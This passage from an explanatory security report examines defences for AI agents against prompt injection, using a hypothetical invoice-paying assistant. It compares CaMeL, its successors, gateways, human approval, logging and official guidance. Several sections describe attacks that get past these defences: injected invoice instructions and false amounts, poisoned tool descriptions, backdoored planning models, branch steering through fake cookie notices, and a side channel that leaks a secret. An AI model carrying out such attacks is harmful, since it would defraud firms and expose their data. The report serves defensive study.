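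Newer models do better against fixed attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack cases tested without any added defence, but warns against reading this as general robustness.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, has the agent write its plan before it reads any untrusted data, so the data can't add new steps. It doesn't try to recognise malicious text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the design combines rules about where data may go with Willison's 2023 idea of splitting an agent between two models.

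Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant to pay this morning's invoice from a supplier called Baker if it matches the order.

1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the order, and pays Baker if the amounts match.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
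3. When the program needs information from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This reading model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source. Anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies. One policy might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

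The planning model never receives the invoice's contents, so an instruction hidden there reaches only the reading model, which can't act on it. But the data can still determine which planned steps the program takes.

| What the attacker puts in the invoice | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the mailbox | Nothing, because the plan has no step that forwards mail |
| A new bank account | Nothing if the plan uses the account on file; otherwise a policy can block the payment |
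| A false amount for an order with a fixed price | The plan's comparison with the order catches it |
| Two extra hours on a bill for hourly work | The assistant pays for them |
| A false "urgent" label, when the plan pays urgent invoices first | The assistant pays sooner |

The extra hours go undetected because the plan calls for a number there and the invoice contains one. To catch the error, the firm would have to compare the invoice with an independent record, such as a timesheet.

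CaMeL also has to trust some components that earlier attacks exploited. Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description can influence the plan. A malicious skill could presumably do the same if the planning model reads it. A backdoored planning model, or a router that rewrites its output, can add a harmful step directly. The firm's policies might still block the resulting tool call, but only if they cover that case.

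### What CaMeL's protection costs

The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that CaMeL did much better on it than several simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the words the test checked for.

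Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with newer models on the 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own system, Randori.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 completed runs |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| Randori | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 runs |

The policies stopped the few attacks that fixed planning had missed, but CaMeL then completed only about half as many tasks. Some legitimate tasks require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on its contents, which a strict policy forbids. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks and the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. About a third of the planned attack runs with policies on didn't finish. A similar system called TypeGuard also completed fewer of AgentDojo's messaging tasks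 with policies on, 8 of 21 compared with 15 when they were off.

Fixed planning blocks many attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never include. In one exception, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out a range of instructions, and an attacker could then choose among them.

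The researchers also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret causes the program to skip the step, the variable stays unlabelled, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. A program could use this to disclose whether the firm's bank balance exceeds a certain sum. A normal planning model is unlikely to write such a program, but a backdoored one might.

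*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. Developers using CaMeL also have to document the format of every tool's results, since the planning model can't look at a result before deciding how to use it.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Randori tries to recover the lost tasks through endorsements, which are lines in the plan that each allow a particular piece of untrusted data to be used in a sensitive action. The planning model has to write them before the agent reads any real data. Randori also runs its plan in a simulated environment first, and Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that rules out the kind of tracking gap they found in CaMeL.

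In both successful attacks on Randori, the attacker replaced a file that specified what the agent should pay. Without endorsements, Randori blocked every attack in the tests, but its task completion rate was 10 to 13 percentage points lower. The firm faces the same choice with its invoice assistant. If it allows the assistant to pay invoices as written, labels can't separate a false invoice from a real one.

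Another successor, multi-CaMeL, deals with agents that delegate work. If the invoice assistant and the tax agent both run CaMeL, and the assistant pastes a supplier's email into its question to the tax agent, the tax agent treats the whole question as its user's request. Its planning model therefore reads the email and may follow instructions in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on three agents that each used CaMeL.

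Multi-CaMeL sends the question and the data separately. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the question, and the interpreter blocks any question that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is only about nine attacks out of 4,745, and the tests used a fixed set of attacks.

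On a separate benchmark of delegated work, using CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The tax company would have to adopt multi-CaMeL too, and the invoice firm couldn't easily check that it had.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the plan has to allow for surprises such as pop-ups and failed clicks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for these in advance. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, so an agent that normally completed 70% of its tasks would complete at most about 40%.

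The extra branches also give an attacker more to exploit. If a plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that imitates one can lead the agent to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker adds no new step to the plan, so setting the plan in advance doesn't prevent the attack.

*CaMeLoT* addresses a different limit of CaMeL, whose policies check individual tool calls and can't naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as that every payment must eventually appear in the ledger.

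The evidence for this family of designs is promising but not very independent. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper, also co-wrote the papers on multi-CaMeL and computer use. Garby and colleagues tested a rival to their own system. Nasr and colleagues, five of whom had worked on CaMeL, didn't include it among the 12 defences they attacked.

### Gateways in front of tools

A gateway is a program that checks tool calls before they reach the tools. It can reject calls to tools that aren't on an approved list, or compare the account number in a payment with the supplier's record. Injected text can't change fixed rules like these.

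*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which enforces limits on web requests and MCP calls. COBRA can use an approved map of a website to treat operations on the same site differently, which a rule for the whole site can't do. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free text or an effect hidden behind a valid request, such as a request to pay for two hours that nobody worked.

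A gateway protects only the calls that go through it. The invoice assistant's payment tool is built into the host, so payments wouldn't pass through a gateway for MCP traffic. The firm would have to check them in its accounts software. A gateway can also read a lot of sensitive data, so a firm that gets one from an outside supplier has another third party to trust. The NSA calls security proxies for MCP limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

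### Human approval and fatigue

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval before any high-impact action. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent deciding for itself could skip the check. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed human review where an agent deals with third-party services.

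Approval depends on the employee seeing what the agent will actually do, knowing enough to judge it and having time to look. An employee can catch a changed account number wherever the change came from, but approval failed in the WhatsApp demonstration because the confirmation box hid the stolen chats.

Approval also takes time. If the firm receives 200 invoices a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes 100 minutes. If the host requests approval only for new accounts and unusual amounts, there might be four requests a day, and the employee could spend five minutes on each, for a total of 20 minutes.

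An employee who sees fewer requests should also be less likely to approve them out of habit, but data on this kind of fatigue are scarce. Neither the allied agencies nor the NSA cites a measurement of it. The leaked Codex sessions show that some users turn approval off, but not how many harmful calls users with approval fatigue would let through. Researchers could measure that by hiding harmful calls among harmless ones and varying how often the host requests approval.

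### Logs and component inventories

A log can shorten an attack and help the firm repair the damage, though it doesn't prevent the first theft. The NSA recommends recording each call's exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The agent shouldn't be able to change these records, and somebody has to read them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners admit that agents' logs are often huge, repetitive and hard to interpret. Attackers can also target the logs, since they may contain invoices, login keys or the identifiers of conversations with other agents.

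An inventory, often called a software bill of materials when it covers ordinary software, lists the components an agent uses and their versions. When LiteLLM announced its malicious releases, a firm with an accurate inventory could have checked within minutes whether it had installed one, instead of having to search its machines.

The inventory has to match what is running, and it may not if a launcher replaces dependencies without changing the server's version number. An agent's inventory should also cover the model version, the tool descriptions and the skill packages. The NSA suggests scanning the network for unregistered MCP servers. An inventory can't reveal a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

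### Where official advice goes beyond the evidence

The allied guidance came out on 30 April 2026, according to the NSA (2026). Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises organisations to start small, expand an agent's powers gradually, and prioritise containment and reversible actions over efficiency. By this standard, the invoice assistant could perhaps match invoices to orders but shouldn't make payments on its own. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on minimum permissions, human approval, logging and checking third-party tools.

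The NSA's separate guidance on MCP is more technical. Besides sandboxes, logs and inventories, it recommends choosing maintained servers and keeping tools for public data apart from those for sensitive data. It also recommends that each tool check that its inputs have the expected form, and that each program treat another tool's output as untrusted.

Neither document says how much any of its measures reduces successful attacks. This is a minor problem for least privilege, since an agent without permission to pay strangers can't pay them. It is a bigger problem in three other cases:

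- Both documents recommend filters for injected instructions, although adaptive attackers have beaten many of them. The allied guidance does say that input controls only partly reduce the risk.
- The allied guidance recommends having agents check one another's work, and would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. If the agents share a model, they may all miss the same forgery.
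- It also recommends reputation scores for agents, without evidence that a low score would appear before an attack.

The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This supports their cautious advice about which tasks to give an agent, but it also means a firm can't treat their list of measures as proof of safety.

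### Testing a stricter MCP

The NSA suggests adding a digital signature, an expiry time and protection against repeated messages to MCP. These additions would make it harder for someone between the client and the server to alter a payment call or send it twice. They wouldn't stop tool poisoning, because a malicious server can validly sign its own poisoned tool description. The NSA reports no tests of these additions.

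Maloyan and Namiot tested a stricter design that blocks data flow between servers. It stopped most cross-server attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by about a third. The test used models from 2024, so the block may add less protection for models that resist more attacks on their own, while much of the drop in completed tasks would remain.

Multi-CaMeL suggests a less drastic approach, in which data can pass between components but can't become instructions. It lowered performance on delegated tasks by about 25 percentage points in total, compared with 32 for Maloyan and Namiot's isolation, but the benchmarks and models differ too much to rank the two. Neither result shows how a hardened MCP would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

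### Matching safeguards to exposures

For the invoice assistant, the cheapest strong protection is a payment limit enforced by the bank or the accounts software. It works whichever component fails, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

| Exposure | Safeguards that help most | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, substituted or easily hijacked model | Least privilege; payment checks outside the model | Harmful actions within the limits |
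| Router that reads or changes messages | Payment checks; human approval of the actual call | Theft of anything in the messages; plausible false amounts |
| Poisoned tool description | A list of approved tools; least privilege | Misuse of permitted tools, even with CaMeL |
| Instructions in mail or other tool results | CaMeL with policies; least privilege | False figures; steering between planned steps |
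| Tool update that steals data | Sandbox with listed addresses; inventory | Theft through a permitted service |
| Malicious skill package | Human review of the text; sandbox for scripts | Bad instructions that look like normal procedure |
| Flaw in a login procedure | Narrow, short-lived credentials; logs | Misuse until the credential expires |
| Dishonest agent at another company | Sending less data; human checks of important answers | Misuse of the data it needs; convincing false answers |
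| Compromised component that many firms share | Inventory; sandbox; logs | Damage before anyone discovers the problem |
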